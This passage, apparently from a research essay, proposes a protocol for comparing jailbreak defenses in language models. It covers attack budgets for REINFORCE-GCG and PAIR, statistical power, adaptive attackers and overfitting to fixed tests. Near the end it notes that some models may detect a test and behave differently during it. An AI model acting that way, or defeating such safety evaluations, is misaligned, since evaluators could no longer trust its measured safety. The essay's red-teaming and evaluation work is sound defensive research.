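| Attack those copies | 4 × 2 × 300 behaviors × 2 | 4,800 |
| Attack the undefended model and three released checkpoints | 4 × 300 behaviors × 2 | 2,400 |
| Total | | 13,216 |

The total is more than six times what Simko and colleagues used, and adding a second base model would roughly double it. The total excludes human labeling, rewording attacks and the work of designing an attack for each defense.

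The training estimate is too high for most methods. Twenty runs would take about 7 GPU-hours for circuit breakers and at most 10 for AnchorRep. Even if RepBend took 12 hours per run, tuning all four defenses would take about 500 GPU-hours instead of 960. Nearly all the compute goes into the attacks, so teams have little reason to cut back on tuning the defenses they compare against.

### A cheaper version

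A smaller team could give each defense ten training runs and use ready-made attack prompts to choose its settings. It could then run REINFORCE-GCG on 100 test behaviors against the undefended model and one copy of each defense. It would test two more copies of each defense, and the released checkpoints, with only the ready-made prompts. Training would take up to 576 GPU-hours and the REINFORCE-GCG attacks 1,000, for a total of about 1,600, which is less than Simko and colleagues used.

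The reduced protocol mainly loses precision. With 100 behaviors, an unpaired test has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in ASR from 20% to about 7%, but it would usually miss a drop from 10% to 5%. With 300 behaviors, a paired test would probably detect the smaller drop if the two defenses' results had a correlation of about 0.5. The reduced protocol could therefore confirm a gain as large as the triplet defense's under REINFORCE-GCG, but not a lead of a few points.

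It also makes the comparison somewhat less fair. Ten runs favor methods that work well with most settings over methods that need careful tuning. Using ready-made prompts to choose settings may favor defenses that stop only familiar attacks. The team also wouldn't know how much results under the strong attack vary between trained copies. The team should still keep the human labels and the limit on failed harmless requests, because both take little compute and the ranking can be badly wrong without them.

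### Objections

The most obvious objection to larger tests, which Beyer and colleagues raise themselves, is that they would slow research down and make it harder for university groups to take part. They add that even 50 requests can be enough when an effect is large, and cite an attack that came close to 100% success on 50 requests. A test of that size works well for showing that a defense fails, since 50 successes out of 50 imply a true success rate of at least about 93%. But showing that one defense is slightly better than another takes far more data.

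Research has found that 100 carefully selected questions can reliably estimate a model's score on the more than 15,000 in MMLU. A similarly small set of behaviors might work for jailbreaks. But selecting it would probably require results from many defended models on a much larger set, and the selection could become outdated when a new kind of defense appears.

Small tests can also increase the total compute needed. Beyer and colleagues point out that when each team picks its own subset of behaviors, the next team often has to rerun every rival defense on yet another subset. With a shared test and published answers, adding a fifth defense would take up to 240 GPU-hours for tuning and 600 for attacking one copy. This saves compute only until someone finds a stronger attack, because all the defenses then need testing again.

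Relying on outsiders to catch mistakes is also risky. In image classification, independent researchers broke more than 50 published defenses. Schwinn and colleagues doubt this will happen with language models, because attacking them takes so much more time and compute that few researchers will have the means or incentive.

The protocol can equalize the effort spent on attacks, but it can't standardize an adaptive attacker, who succeeds by noticing something particular about one defense. A team that developed one of the defenses could spend the same number of working days and GPU-hours attacking each, but it would still know its own best and might not want to break it. One remedy is to have the developers of each defense attack the others. Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage attacks that have no open code or don't belong to an established framework. That would make results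 easier to compare, but a strict version would exclude tailored attacks when they are new and most informative. It seems better to report standard and tailored attacks separately.

Developers who knew exactly which attacks and behaviors a fixed protocol would use could also overfit to them, even without meaning to. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Beyer and colleagues describe a likely case among jailbreak defenses. R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks, is fairly resistant to other attacks that try to elicit the same opening words from the model, but it remains vulnerable to PAIR, which relies much less on those words.

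Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable set of test items with hidden ones that change regularly. Hidden items are harder for outsiders to check, so the organizers should publish them after each round and write new ones. The protocol can also limit attackers' computing time while letting them choose their methods. A rule that allows 100 GPU-hours for attacking each defense will go out of date more slowly than a list of prompts.

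Beyer and colleagues question more broadly whether better measurement is necessary, since machine learning often advances despite flawed measures. They cite evidence that improvements in network design found on one dataset often carry over to others, and they note that image generators improved rapidly while researchers were criticizing the standard measures of image quality. They add that a perfectly objective definition of a successful jailbreak may not exist because language is ambiguous, and that judges are improving anyway.

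Image generators are a weak comparison because anyone can see which of two pictures is better, whereas a defense's weakness stays hidden until someone finds an attack that works. Defenses for image classifiers are a closer precedent, and in that field poor evaluation let many ineffective methods pass as progress. Ambiguous language is a better reason to distrust any single judge than to avoid comparing judges with people.

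Their argument is more convincing for new ideas than for rankings. A small, imperfect test can show that a new loss is promising, and requiring 13,000 GPU-hours before publication would do more harm than good. The full protocol is for papers that claim to beat a particular rival defense, especially by a few percentage points.

Beyer and colleagues also warn that some models may detect a test and behave differently during it. The protocol doesn't solve this problem, because every step except the training relies on the model's answers. The group suggests also studying models' internal mechanisms. For representation-level defenses, that could mean checking whether the harmful representation disappears under attack or whether the model can still access it in another way.
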